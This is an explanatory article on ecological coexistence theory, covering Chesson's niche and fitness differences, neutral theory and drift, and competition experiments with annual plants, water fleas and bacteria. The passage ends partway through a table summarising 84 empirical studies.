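Chesson's fitness also differs from fitness in evolutionary biology, which usually means a long-term growth rate. His κ ranks whole species by how well they are adapted to conditions in a given area. If they cannot coexist, the species with the largest κ excludes the others. A bird could be larger, faster or cleverer than its competitor and still have the lower κ because it needs too much food.

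MacArthur's model takes the Lotka–Volterra form only if the resources adjust much faster than their consumers. Sakarchi and Germain illustrate this in a paper also called *MacArthur's consumer-resource model*. A consumer whose food could regrow at a rate of 2 increased smoothly to a steady level, but when they cut that rate to 0.2, consumer and food oscillated.

### The largest gap that each overlap allows

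The largest disadvantage that a weaker species can survive is 1/ρ, so halving the overlap doubles this limit. The second column of the table illustrates how different two species must be when there are two equally good foods and each species prefers a different one, as the birds do.

| Niche overlap (ρ) | How fast each species eats the other's favourite food, compared with its own | Largest disadvantage the weaker species can survive |
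|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 1.11-fold |
| 0.6 | 33% | 1.67-fold |
| 0.5 | 27% | twofold |
| 0.1 | 5% | tenfold |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | a hundredfold |

Species with similar diets can therefore coexist only if they are nearly equal competitors. A species at a hundredfold competitive disadvantage can survive only if its diet barely overlaps with its competitor's. Coexistence is possible at any fitness difference only when the overlap is zero, because the species then do not compete.

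The same scale applies to the limits of other mechanisms. When birth rates varied fourfold and a fifth of adults died each year, the storage effect let a reef fish persist despite a disadvantage of up to 1.95-fold. Under constant conditions, two species would need a niche overlap of about 0.51 to allow the same disadvantage.

If the two species are equally fit, they can coexist at any niche overlap ρ below 1. But protection from exclusion may be weak, since a rare species then grows at a fraction 1 − ρ of the rate it would reach in an empty habitat, which is only 1% at an overlap of 0.99.

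### Stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms

In his 2000 review, Chesson described two ways that mechanisms promote coexistence. A stabilizing mechanism increases the harm that members of a species do to each other relative to the harm they do to other species. In the two-species formula, this lowers ρ and so widens the range of fitness ratios that allow coexistence. An equalizing mechanism brings the fitness ratio closer to 1 without widening that range.

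Predators can act as equalizers. When species 1 needs 2.5 units of food, its fitness ratio is 0.5 and it dies out. Suppose a predator whose numbers stay constant kills enough birds of species 2 that the species needs 2 units instead of 1 to replace its losses. The overlap stays at 0.6, but the ratio rises above it to 0.75, so species 1 now increases when rare.

The predator allows species 1 to persist only because the two bird species eat different seeds. If both had the diet of species 1, their niche overlap would be 1. The predator would again raise the fitness ratio from 0.5 to 0.75, but species 1 would still decline when rare, at a third of the rate without the predator.

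The growth rate of a rare species 1 shows why this always happens. It is

r1 (1 − ρ κ2/κ1)

With ρ = 1, species 1's growth rate when rare is positive only if κ1 is larger than κ2. Species 2 needs κ2 to be larger than κ1, so they cannot both increase when rare. With r1 = 1, a rare species at a 1.1-fold disadvantage shrinks by half in about 7 units of time, and one at a 1.01-fold disadvantage in about 69. An equalizing mechanism can make this time arbitrarily long, but once the disadvantage is gone, growth when rare is zero. A species that a storm has made rare then has no tendency to recover, and any combination of abundances that fills the habitat can persist until something disturbs it. If the mechanism goes further and reverses the disadvantage, the other species declines.

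Stable coexistence requires stabilizing mechanisms, while equalizing mechanisms reduce how much stabilization the weaker species needs. Nearly equal competitors can therefore coexist with only a small niche difference.

Chesson told Sridhar that one mechanism can be both stabilizing and equalizing, and that people often miss this. Many readers of the review thought the two words described separate kinds of mechanism. In the bird example, suppose species 1 begins to eat berries at a rate of 1, species 2 ignores them, and berries are as plentiful and nourishing as each kind of seed. The overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.57, and the fitness ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Most of the benefit to species 1 comes from the higher fitness ratio.

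If species 2 found the berries instead and ate them at a rate of 0.3, the overlap would also fall slightly. But species 2's advantage would grow from 1.5-fold to 1.64-fold, and species 1's growth when rare would drop from 10% of its maximum to 2%. A new niche difference can thus hurt the weaker species if the stronger one gains more food from it.

### Dividing the growth rate when conditions fluctuate

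The formulas for ρ and κ assume that competition coefficients stay constant, so they do not cover the storage effect or relative nonlinearity. In 1994 Chesson divided the invasion growth rate into parts, one for each broad kind of mechanism.

The starting point is a species' growth rate at one moment, approximated as

r ≈ E − C + γEC

E is the effect of the environment, such as temperature or rain, and C is the growth lost to competition. Both are measured in units of growth, relative to a baseline at which the population neither grows nor shrinks. The last term lets the harm from competition vary with the environment. If γ is negative, competition reduces a species' growth less in bad years, which is the buffering that the storage effect requires.

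Averaged over time, the growth rate becomes approximately

average E − average C + γ × covariance of E and C

Average competition depends on the average level of whatever limits the species, such as food. If the response to food is curved, it also depends on how much food varies. The average growth rate therefore has three parts: one that depends on average conditions, one on variance and one on covariance.

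These parts must be compared between species to show what helps a rare species, or invader. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms*, describe the calculation as two steps, "decompose and compare". An established species, or resident, has a long-run growth rate of zero, since otherwise it would die out or increase without limit. An ecologist can therefore subtract the resident's growth rate from the invader's without changing the invader's total. Subtracting part by part removes whatever helps or harms both species equally and leaves the advantages or disadvantages of being the invader.

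The parts of the resident's growth rate sometimes need scaling before the subtraction. In the nest-site model, where F is the fraction of empty sites, suppose the resident grows at F − 0.2 and the invader at 2F − 0.6, so the invader responds twice as strongly to empty sites. Subtracting twice the resident's growth rate gives (2F − 0.6) − 2(F − 0.2) = −0.2. F cancels, so the invader declines at an average rate of 0.2 however much F fluctuates. With several species and more kinds of limitation than residents, no scaling can cancel them all, and ecologists later disagreed about which scaling to use.

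For fluctuations over time, the comparison gives

invasion growth rate ≈ variation-independent part + relative nonlinearity + storage effect

The variation-independent part covers whatever would still operate under average conditions. It includes constant advantages, such as a lower need for food, and the benefits of having different foods or enemies. This part alone determines what happens to the two birds.

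The relative nonlinearity term is the difference between how much the invader and the resident gain or lose from variation in the limiting factor. It is zero if their growth curves are both straight or bend equally.

The storage effect term is the difference between the two species in the product of γ and the covariance of E and C. When γ is negative, a common species' high covariance lowers its average growth, while a rare species avoids most of this loss.

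The table applies the split to species A and B, which share one fluctuating food, and to a reef fish whose competitor produces 1.5 times as many young. The first column of numbers gives growth under constant conditions, and the rest of the growth comes from the fluctuations.

| Rare species | Variation-independent part | Relative nonlinearity | Storage effect | Invasion growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
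| Species A, good at coping with scarcity; food stays constant while B is common | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Species B, good at using a surplus; food swings while A is common | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Reef fish with a stronger competitor | −0.07 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Species B and the reef fish would both die out under constant conditions. The reef fish gains nothing from relative nonlinearity because the two fish have the same death rate and so respond to competition along the same curve.

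Chesson also defined stabilization and fitness differences in this setting. In the 2000 review, a species' fitness disadvantage was its variation-independent growth when nothing stabilizes coexistence, and stabilization came from the mechanisms that could offset this disadvantage. In 2003 he defined stabilization for the whole community as the average of all species' invasion growth rates, each adjusted for that species' sensitivity to competition. A species' fitness difference is then how far its adjusted rate lies above or below this average.

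The weaker reef fish grows at 0.05 a year when rare and the stronger one at 0.28. The average, 0.165, measures stabilization, and the weaker fish's disadvantage is the 0.115 by which it falls below that average. It persists because the stabilization is larger than the disadvantage. A positive average does not guarantee coexistence, because one species' high growth rate when rare can outweigh another's negative rate.

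According to Barabás and colleagues, this is a separate line of work from the formulas for ρ and κ, which apply only to pairs of species and to the Lotka–Volterra model and its relatives. Most studies that cite the 2000 review still use those formulas. The two versions of "fitness difference" are not interchangeable, because one is a ratio and the other is a difference between growth rates.

### Adding differences between places

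Chesson (2000), in *General theory of competitive coexistence in spatially-varying environments*, applied the same division to variation across space. Relative nonlinearity and the storage effect both have spatial versions, which average over places instead of years. He expected the storage effect to be more common in nature in its spatial version than in its temporal one, and relative nonlinearity to be less common, because the spatial and temporal versions depend on different features of how species live.

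Spatial variation also adds fitness-density covariance, a term that temporal variation lacks, because a population can gather where it grows best but not in good years. The comparison again subtracts the resident's value from the invader's.

In this general model, every contribution to the invasion growth rate falls under one of the four terms. Chesson took this to mean that they fully describe the opportunities for coexistence in a landscape that varies from place to place. The list is complete because his approximation of growth includes only linear effects, curvature and the interaction between environment and competition.

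### Why the fluctuations have to be small

The approximation replaces each species' true growth curve with a parabola that fits closely near the point where the species' growth rate is zero. The fit worsens as conditions move away from that point.

Species A, which copes well with scarcity, shows how the error grows with the size of the swings in food. Its growth rate per individual is 2R/(1 + R) − 0.8, where R is the amount of food. If food swings 0.1 above and below an average of 0.7, the approximation and the exact average agree to within 0.001. If the swing is 0.5, the approximation gives a growth rate of −0.08, while the true average is −0.09. The species declines either way, but the error could change the predicted outcome for a species closer to breaking even.

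The statistical pattern of the fluctuations must also stay the same over time. Slow climate change that alters the average year breaks this condition, because the species then has no single long-run growth rate to divide.

Another difficulty arises even in a constant environment, because removing a species to test its invasion can change conditions greatly. Species 1 leaves 80% of the large seeds when it is the only bird in the habitat, while species 2 leaves 10%. A parabola that fits well near one of these levels may fit badly near the other. This doesn't matter for these two birds, because their growth rises in a straight line with food. If their feeding levelled off when seeds were plentiful, the error could be substantial, and Barabás and colleagues recommend checking the approximation separately for each model.

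## Neutral theory and mechanisms that only slow exclusion, 2001 to 2009

When two species are equally fit and overlap completely in their niches, Chesson's formulas predict neither exclusion nor recovery from rarity. In *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography* (2001), the American ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed that many diverse communities are close to this case. His neutral theory assumes that every individual has the same chances of dying and reproducing, whatever its species. Abundances then change only by chance, a process called ecological drift. Drift alone would eventually eliminate all species but one, but in a large region it works so slowly that newly evolved species can replace the ones that disappear.

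### How drift works

*Neutral Theory and Relative Species Abundance in Ecology*, which Hubbell wrote with Volkov, Banavar and another colleague, models a local community such as a plot of forest. At most steps, the model picks two individuals at random. If they belong to different species, either one is equally likely to die, and an offspring of the other replaces it. With a small probability m, the model instead replaces one random individual with an immigrant from the surrounding region. Species that are common in the region supply more of the immigrants.

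In *Population Density as an Equalizing (or Misbalancing) Mechanism for Species Coexistence*, Guariento (2013) analyzed two species without immigration. A species that starts with n of the K individuals eventually takes over with probability n/K, so one with 30% of the community wins 30% of the time. Before one species takes over, an average of n(K − n) individuals die and are replaced by members of the other species.

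If two species split a community of 10,000 equally, one takes over after an average of 25 million replacements of an individual of one species by an individual of the other. When replacements within a species are also counted, this takes about 6,900 generations. The number of generations is proportional to the size of the community. If one species starts with a single individual among 10,000, it usually dies out, and one of the two species takes over after about 10 generations on average.

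Guariento also gives the probability of a takeover when the species are unequal:

(1 − xⁿ)/(1 − xᴷ)

Here x is a species' chance of losing an individual to its competitor divided by its chance of gaining one. The table gives the formula's results for a species with a 1% disadvantage (x = 1.01) that starts with half of the community's individuals.

| Individuals in the community | Generations until one of two equal species takes over | Chance that a species with a 1% disadvantage takes over |
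|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 690 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | practically none |

Chance can outweigh a small competitive disadvantage in a small community but not in a large one. In a community of 10,000 individuals, the weaker species would have a 38% chance of outlasting the stronger one only if its disadvantage were about 0.01%.

A head start in numbers helps the weaker species, but less so in larger communities. With a 1% disadvantage and 90% of the individuals, it displaces the stronger species 85% of the time in a community of 100 and 37% of the time in a community of 1,000. Species with a small advantage are also often lost by chance when they first arrive. In a large community, a single individual with a 1% advantage has only about a 1% chance of founding a population that takes over. With a tenfold advantage, the chance is 90%.

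### Fitting the abundances of forest trees

Neutral theory predicts how many species in a community are rare and how many are common. In the wider region, the expected number of species with n individuals is θxⁿ/n, where x is a number just below 1 and θ measures the region's diversity. If θ is 47, about 47 species have one individual, 24 have two and 16 have three. A single plot should contain fewer very rare species than this formula gives, because rare species easily die out locally and immigrants of the same species seldom arrive.

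Volkov and colleagues compared this prediction with counts of 21,457 trees of 225 species in a 50-hectare plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The neutral model fitted slightly better than the lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which had been the usual description of such data. Its chi-square, a measure of misfit, was 3.20, compared with 3.89 for the lognormal, and it had one adjustable number rather than three. This result contradicted *A test of the unified neutral theory of biodiversity* (McGill 2003), which had favoured the lognormal. At Pasoh in Malaysia, however, the lognormal fitted slightly better.

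Volkov and colleagues wrote that such fits do not adequately test the theory, because other models can produce similar distributions. They pointed out that a plot would also have few very rare species if rare species grew faster than common ones and so did not stay rare for long. Neutral theory leaves out this advantage of rarity. *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity* starts by assuming the opposite, that species have nothing in common ecologically, and derives the same formula for abundances in the region as neutral theory. Doncaster (2009), in *Ecological Equivalence*, also found that species with contrasting ways of life can show the abundance patterns expected of identical ones. Even so, Matthews and Whittaker (2014) wrote in *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution* that most research on neutral theory has looked only at how abundances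 are distributed.

The theory does worse when its parameters are not fitted to the data it is meant to explain. *Cross-scale ecological theory sheds light on the maintenance of biodiversity* (2017) describes a test on the same Panamanian plot in which the parameters were set independently of the plot's species counts, and the model predicted only about a twentieth of the observed number of species represented by a single tree. Alroy (2025), in *What's really happening on the Barro Colorado Island 50 ha forest plot?*, fitted several models to one-hectare parts of the plot and used each to predict the counts in neighbouring parts. The neutral distribution had almost no predictive power, though the preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

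### Equalizing without stabilizing

Species differ visibly in size, seeds and growth, so they can be equally fit only if the advantages and disadvantages of these traits cancel out. Purves and Turnbull, in *Different but equal*, consider exact cancellation extremely unlikely. Only one trade-off among the traits gives equal fitness, and even then random differences between species or variation in performance between places or years would make fitness unequal. They argue that without niche differences, even small departures from the trade-off would quickly eliminate some of a community's species.

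How quickly depends on how unequal the species remain. Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, use a model of annual plants in which λ is the number of seeds that a plant adds to the next generation when it has no neighbours. Competition then reduces this number. If each plant harms both species equally, the ratio between the two species' numbers changes every year by the ratio of their λ's. A weaker species that starts with half the community therefore declines as follows:

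| Advantage of the stronger species | Generations until the weaker one falls to 1% | Generations until it falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 | 6 |
| Twofold | 7 | 20 |
| 10% | 48 | 145 |
| 1% | 460 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 14,000 |

An equalizing mechanism, which narrows the fitness difference, moves a pair of species down the table. Reducing a tenfold disadvantage to 1% makes the weaker species' decline take over 200 times as long. For trees that replaced themselves once a century, 460 generations would be 46,000 years, about four times as long as the time since the last ice age. But the weaker species still declines in every row, because it gains nothing from becoming rare.

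A larger community only slightly delays the loss of a weaker species. With a 1% disadvantage, the species falls from half of 10,000 individuals to a single individual in about 930 generations, and from half of 100,000 in about 1,160. When the species are equal, drift takes ten times as long to eliminate one of them in the larger community. The slow losses that neutral theory relies on therefore occur in large communities only if the differences between species are far smaller than 1%.

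### Neutrality within Chesson's scheme

Adler and colleagues argued that Chesson's scheme contains both niche theory and neutral theory, so the two are not rivals. Neutrality is the special case in which species are equally fit and nothing stabilizes their coexistence. They concluded that ecologists should measure how strong stabilization is and how large the fitness differences are in each community. A diverse community might combine strong stabilization with large fitness differences, or weak stabilization with small ones.

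They illustrated this with six pairs of annual plants. The growth factors in the table follow from their model, and a factor below 1 means the weaker species declines when rare.

| λ of the weaker and stronger species | Competition between species, relative to competition within them | Yearly growth factor of the weaker species when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 100% | 1.00 | Drift |
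| 10 and 10 | 95% | 1.05 | Both persist |
| 9.8 and 10.2 | 100% | 0.96 | Slow exclusion |
| 7.2 and 12.8 | 100% | 0.56 | Fast exclusion |
| 8.1 and 11.9 | 55% | 1.16 | Both persist |
| 7.2 and 12.8 | 55% | 0.96 | Slow exclusion |

The weaker species in the third and last pairs decline at the same rate when rare. The species in one pair are nearly equal but have no niche difference, while those in the other have a large niche difference that does not quite offset a 1.8-fold gap in λ. A small increase in stabilization would save the weaker species in either pair.

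Signs of chance, such as erratic abundances or seeds that fail to reach suitable ground, do not show that a community is neutral. Adler and colleagues note that both also occur in communities with strong niche differences, and that in a small enough community drift can eliminate species despite strong stabilization. Instead, they proposed removing the stabilization and seeing how fast species disappear. In plots of annual plants, a researcher could take away some seeds of any species that became rare and add seeds of any that became common, which would cancel the advantage of rarity. If diversity then fell quickly, niche differences must have been maintaining it. (Other ecologists later disputed that niche-based and neutral coexistence form a single continuum.)

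### Removing niche differences from a plant community

Two of the three authors, Levine and HilleRisLambers, carried out this experiment with ten species of annual plants on serpentine soil in southern California (*The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, 2009). They compared plots with and without the effects of niche differences over two generations. All the plots began with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided equally among the species.

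In ten control plots, they collected the seeds the plants produced and sowed them in the same proportions in new plots next to the old ones. In the ten removal plots, they measured how well each species germinated, survived and set seed. They then used a model to calculate how fast each species' population would have grown if every plant had limited all species equally, and sowed the next generation in the resulting proportions. In both treatments, they allowed for seeds that stay dormant in the soil and kept the total weight of seed constant.

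Without niche differences, the species' growth rates varied by several orders of magnitude. After two generations, Shannon diversity, an index that rises with the number of species and the evenness of their abundances, was a third lower in the removal plots than in the controls. The gap of 0.67 was about the same as that between a community of ten equally common species and one of five. Levine and HilleRisLambers also simulated ten identical species 100,000 times, and drift produced a gap this large in fewer than one run in 10,000.

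Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009) projected that without niche differences one species, the sage *Salvia columbariae*, would make up 99.9% of the community within 15 years, or 29 years by a second method of calculation. In separate plots, they varied how common each species was and found that populations grew faster when they were rare.

The experiment depends on the model used to remove the niche differences, which the researchers chose because it described their plants' seed production best among eight candidates. Levine said in Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity* that about 10% of his colleagues did not believe the result, and that using a model to eliminate every niche difference could seem too good to be true. But the experiment may understate the importance of niches, because collecting and resowing the seeds each year prevented the species from benefiting from differences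 in how they spread, and two years are too short for most effects of a variable climate to appear.

Niche differences did not protect all ten species equally. In an earlier trial, Levine and Hille Ris Lambers sowed each species at between 1% and 100% of the community (*Niche and neutral controls over the coexistence of serpentine annual plants*, 2007). The small woolly plant *Micropus californicus* gained very little from being rare, because so few of its seeds germinated that competition hardly affected the population. Hille Ris Lambers and Levine later analyzed three years of data and identified two or three dominant competitors (*Niche differences and fitness differences drive competitive coexistence and exclusion*, 2013). Several weaker species persisted alongside them but declined steeply once the experiment removed their niche advantage. The analysis suggested that about six of the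 ten species needed niche differences to coexist.

### Nearly equal species in a changing environment

Another problem with drift as an explanation of real communities is that observed abundances change faster and by larger amounts than random births and deaths can explain, as Kessler, Shnerb and Amir (2025) note in *The dominant–egalitarian transition in species-rich communities*. They analyse a version of neutral theory in which conditions favour different species at different times, but all species have the same fitness on average.

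Species that do equally well on average can still become very unequal in abundance. Suppose that each year one of two species, chosen with equal odds, doubles relative to the other. After 100 years, there is a 37% chance that one outnumbers the other by at least 1,000 to 1. The rarer species then needs at least ten more good years than bad ones to catch up, and being rare does not make good years more likely. Kessler and colleagues call this effect "stickiness". In their model, one species takes over nearly the whole community unless immigrants keep the others from becoming too rare.

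With immigration, the model produces two kinds of community. If the environment fluctuates little, the number of species that make up half of all individuals rises in proportion to the total number of species. If it fluctuates strongly, a few species dominate, and in one set of simulations doubling the number of species raised the number of dominant ones by only about 23%. A small drop in immigration can tip a community from the first kind to the second. An increase in the community's total size can do the same, although a larger size protects diversity when drift acts alone.

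Kessler and colleagues fitted the model to abundance data from several large groups. Trees in the Amazon basin matched the more even kind of community, human gut bacteria and ocean microbes matched the kind with a few dominant species, and the world's birds fell on the boundary. The researchers acknowledge that such fits cannot rule out other explanations, including interactions between species that make their numbers fluctuate chaotically in a constant environment.

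The storage effect could in principle help the rare species in such a community, but Kessler and colleagues expect it to weaken as the number of species grows. Their model also produced both kinds of community when the species differed slightly in competitive strength. Larger differences in average fitness would eliminate most species when niches overlap heavily, so the model applies only where those differences are very small.

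## Measuring niche and fitness differences in experiments, 2009 to 2026

Neutral theory assumes that species are almost equally fit, and ecologists can test this by growing species together and counting their offspring. The 2009 experiment on serpentine soil compared whole communities with and without niche differences. Most later experiments estimate the niche overlap and fitness ratio of many separate pairs of species. Researchers often choose annual plants because they produce all their offspring within one year, so counting a plant's seeds measures its lifetime reproductive success.

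### From sowing to seed count

In *Small rainfall changes drive substantial changes in plant coexistence*, Van Dyke, Levine and Kraft (2022) asked whether slightly drier weather changes which plants can coexist. They chose six annual species from a Californian grassland, which make 15 pairs. In October 2018 they cleared 106 plots, each 60 by 75 cm. They sowed 96 plots with a background of one species at one of four densities, and left the other ten without background plants. The highest density was 12 grams of seed per square metre, about one and a half times the natural density.

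Within each plot they marked out 12 small squares, two for each species, and sowed 25 live seeds in the centre of each square. In January they counted how many had germinated and thinned each square to a single seedling. Every species therefore grew alone in some plots, among its own kind in others, and among each of its competitors in others.

From February to June 2019, plastic shelters kept most of the rain off all the plots. After each storm, the researchers sprayed the collected water back onto half of them. The other half received 20% less rain over the plants' lives. Sheltering every plot reduced the risk that the shelters would cause a difference between the two groups. At the end, the researchers had seed counts for more than 1,600 plants and the number of neighbours within 10 cm of each.

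They also needed to know how many ungerminated seeds survive in the soil. Researchers had already measured this at the site by burying bags of seed for a year and testing how many were still alive.

### The annual plant model

The researchers then fitted these data to a model of how fast each species grows:

N(t+1)/N(t) = (1 − g)s + gλ/(1 + Σ α g N)

N(t) is the number of a species' seeds in the soil in the autumn of year t, and the left side is the factor by which that number changes in a year. A fraction g of the seeds germinate, and a fraction s of the rest survive until the next autumn, so ungerminated seeds contribute (1 − g)s to this factor. A plant without neighbours produces λ seeds.

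The sum Σ α g N measures how much competition cuts that output. For each species, including the plant's own, g N is the number of germinated plants and α is the harm each one does. The α's play the same role as in the Lotka–Volterra model, except that competition here divides the seed output instead of being subtracted from the growth rate.

In an example with two species, half of each species' seeds germinate each year, and half of the seeds that don't germinate survive. Without neighbours, a plant of species 1 produces 15 seeds and a plant of species 2 produces 30. Each neighbour of the same species has a competitive effect of 0.5, and each neighbour of the other species has an effect of 0.2. One neighbour of the same species would therefore cut a species 2 plant's output from 30 seeds to 20, while one neighbour of species 1 would cut it to 25.

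In a real experiment the α's and λ's are unknown. A computer searches for the values that bring the model's seed counts as close as possible to the ones in the field. Niche overlap then has the same formula as before, ρ = √(α12 α21 / (α11 α22)), while the fitness ratio has an additional part:

κ2/κ1 = (η2 − 1)/(η1 − 1) × √(α11 α12 / (α21 α22)), where η = gλ / (1 − (1 − g)s)

η is the number of seeds that a species adds for each seed the soil loses, when there is no competition. It is 10 for species 1 and 20 for species 2. The first part of the formula gives 19/9, or about 2.1. The second part is 1, because neither species is more sensitive to competition. Species 2 is therefore 2.1 times as fit. The overlap is 0.4, so species 1 can survive a disadvantage of up to 2.5-fold, and the two coexist.

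Calculating the invasion growth rate directly gives the same answer. Species 2 alone settles at 38 plants in each neighbourhood. A rare plant of species 1 among them produces 15/(1 + 0.2 × 38) ≈ 1.74 seeds, so species 1 multiplies by 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.74 ≈ 1.12 each year.

Seed production counts towards fitness here, unlike breeding speed in the Lotka–Volterra model, because a plant that makes more seeds can replace itself among more neighbours.

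### How less rain changed the predictions

When grown alone with less rain, four of the six species produced about as many seeds as with normal rain, while the other two produced 62% and 71% fewer. Yet the predicted outcome of competition changed for 10 of the 15 pairs. Four pairs could coexist only with normal rain, six only with reduced rain, one in both cases and four in neither.

This can happen in the example above. Suppose that less rain doesn't change how many seeds either species produces without neighbours, but makes species 2 a stronger competitor for the remaining water, raising its effect on species 1 from 0.2 to 0.3.

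| | Normal rain | Less rain |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a species 2 plant on species 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Niche overlap | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Largest disadvantage species 1 can survive | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Actual disadvantage | 2.1-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Yearly growth factor of species 1 when rare | 1.12 | 0.85 |

A single competition coefficient affects both the fitness ratio and the limit that ratio must stay under. Van Dyke and colleagues found that changes in competition altered invasion growth rates more than changes in seed output did across their species pairs, though the statistical evidence was modest (P = 0.044).

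The winter of the experiment was also wet. Even the plots with reduced rain received only 2 cm less than the long-term average, while the others received 10 cm more. Both amounts were within the site's ordinary range, so for most of these pairs the predicted outcome, either coexistence or a win for one species, would change between ordinary years.

Two critics questioned how strongly the data supported the conclusions. Terry (2024), in *Uncertain competition coefficients undermine inferences about coexistence*, pointed to substantial uncertainty in the estimates of competition. Armitage (2024), in *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour*, reanalysed the data and found that the conclusions depended strongly on which competition model he used. When he accounted for uncertainty in the coefficients, most of the predicted changes had relatively weak support.

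The objection is serious because small errors can change the predicted outcome. In the example with normal rain, species 1 persists if the effect of species 2 on it is 0.2 and dies out if it is 0.24, so overestimating this effect by 20% would change the prediction from coexistence to exclusion. Van Dyke and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their estimates, but their headline count of ten pairs uses only the best estimates.

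Lin and Chu's later greenhouse experiment with variable rainfall supports the idea that rain acts mainly through competition. Five pairs of plants could coexist, but four of the pairs no longer could when Lin and Chu removed the fluctuations in competition from their calculations. Removing the fluctuations in how well each species grew by itself did not change which pairs could coexist. This result, too, depends on estimated competition coefficients.

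### Traits and family relationships

Measuring niche overlap is laborious, so ecologists would like to predict it from traits that are quick to measure, such as height or root depth. Kraft, Godoy and Levine (2015), in *Plant functional traits and the multidimensional nature of species coexistence*, tested this approach at the same Californian reserve. They sowed 18 common annual species in 154 plots, at densities from 2 to 16 grams of seed per square metre, and estimated niche and fitness differences for 102 pairs. They also measured 11 traits of each species' leaves, roots, seeds and overall form.

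Only 12 of the 102 pairs had a niche difference large enough to offset their fitness difference, yet all 18 species grow in the reserve. Kraft and colleagues listed processes that their experiment left out and that could help or hinder coexistence, including variation in the soil, year-to-year changes in climate, and plant-eating animals and diseases.

Single traits often predicted which species was the better competitor. Plants that grew taller, rooted more deeply or completed their life cycle later tended to win, mostly because they produced more seeds even without neighbours. No single trait predicted the niche difference, and even the best combination of five traits (root structure, seed size, canopy shape, height and timing) had a correlation of only 0.41 with the measured niche differences.

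Differences in the timing of growth both helped and hindered coexistence. Plants that grow at different times had larger niche differences, as expected if they use water in different months, but the later species also had a larger fitness advantage. The second effect was stronger on balance, since the 12 pairs that could coexist were closer in timing than the other pairs.

Darwin expected close relatives to compete most intensely because they have similar niches. Distant relatives would then coexist more easily if relatedness affected only niches, but less easily if it affected only fitness, because one species would usually be much the stronger competitor. *Phylogenetic relatedness and the determinants of competitive outcomes* (Godoy, Kraft and Levine, 2014) compared these possibilities in 18 annual plant species. Distant relatives differed more in fitness on average, while niche differences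 were unrelated to evolutionary distance. But relatedness did not predict which pairs could coexist, partly because fitness differences also varied more among distant relatives.

In competition experiments with freshwater green algae, Narwani, Alexandrou and colleagues (2013) found that evolutionary distance between species affected neither niche differences nor fitness differences (*Experimental evidence that evolutionary relatedness does not affect the ecological mechanisms*). They also looked at how often 325 pairs of algae occurred together in more than 1,100 North American lakes, and the results agreed with the experiments. *Common Ancestry Is a Poor Predictor of Competitive Traits* found that 13 of 17 traits related to how green algae compete for resources were no more similar in close relatives than in distant ones, which could explain these results.

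These results count against a popular shortcut, which Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used in *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences*. They surveyed a species-rich meadow on the Qinghai–Tibetan Plateau, where estimating every competition coefficient is impractical. Their stand-in for niche differences was the evolutionary distance between neighbouring species, multiplied by the share of the local species that were present. For fitness differences, they used how unevenly the species shared the total plant mass. They concluded that the direction a slope faces changes niche differences but not fitness differences.

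The first measure assumes a link between relatedness and niche differences, which the experiments on Californian annuals and on algae did not find. The second measure mixes niche differences with fitness differences. In the Lotka–Volterra model, if both species would reach the same abundance alone, a species with a 1.5-fold fitness disadvantage makes up 14% of the community at a niche overlap of 0.6 and 41% at an overlap of 0.3. The community is more even at the lower overlap, although the fitness difference is the same.

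### Animals and bacteria

Buche and colleagues compared measurements across groups of organisms in 2022. Gong and colleagues cite this study for the view that niche differences matter more to coexistence than fitness differences do. Bruijning, De Meester and colleagues, who also cite it, write in *Linking Individual Performance to Density‐Dependent Population Dynamics to Understand Temperature‐Mediated Genotype Coexistence* (2025) that almost all field and laboratory applications of the theory concern plants and other organisms that make their own food.

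Bruijning and colleagues applied the theory to an animal, the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They kept six genetic lines from Belgium and six from Norway for four weeks in 114 aquaria, singly or in pairs, at temperatures between 14 and 26°C. Water fleas have no single measure equivalent to a plant's seed count, so they measured growth, survival and several aspects of reproduction in individuals, then used a model to combine these into competition coefficients for the whole population. In both the model and the aquaria, the Belgian lines were more likely to exclude the Norwegian ones in warmer water, partly because the lines differed in how many of their young were female.

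Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch many generations compete. For *Environmental complexity shapes maintenance of bacterial diversity through context-dependent interactions* (2026), Gronniger, Larin-Henriquez and colleagues mixed 26 strains (25 in one of two parallel experiments) from the water inside carnivorous pitcher plants. They grew the mixtures under every combination of simple or complex food, shaken or still cultures, glass beads or none, and steady or fluctuating temperature. They moved a fifth of each culture to fresh food every three days for 39 days.

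More complex conditions generally preserved more strains, but the gain levelled off in the most complex cultures. Complex food had the largest effect. Two kinds of complexity together sometimes preserved more diversity than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes less. Adding up the disadvantage that each mechanism can offset alone therefore may not give the disadvantage that they can offset together.

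However, Gronniger and colleagues measured which strains remained, not whether a strain recovers when rare. If the cultures regrew fully after each transfer, the experiment lasted about 28 doublings. A strain whose share fell by 10% at every doubling would still have about 5% of its original share at the end, and could be mistaken for one that coexists.

### What 84 studies found

In *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026) reviewed the experimental and field work. They searched the more than 7,000 papers that cite Chesson's 2000 review and screened 1,230 of them. Only 84 applied the theory to a real community in the field or laboratory. Of these, 61 measured niche and fitness differences, 24 divided the invasion growth rate into contributions from separate mechanisms, and some did both.

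Studies report growth in different units, so Adler and colleagues could not average the strength of each mechanism across studies. They counted how often each one raised a species' invasion growth rate instead of lowering it. If a mechanism had no real effect, measurement error would make about half the estimates positive.

| Mechanism | Estimates | Share that were positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
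| Storage effect over time | 94 | 69% | 49% to 84% |
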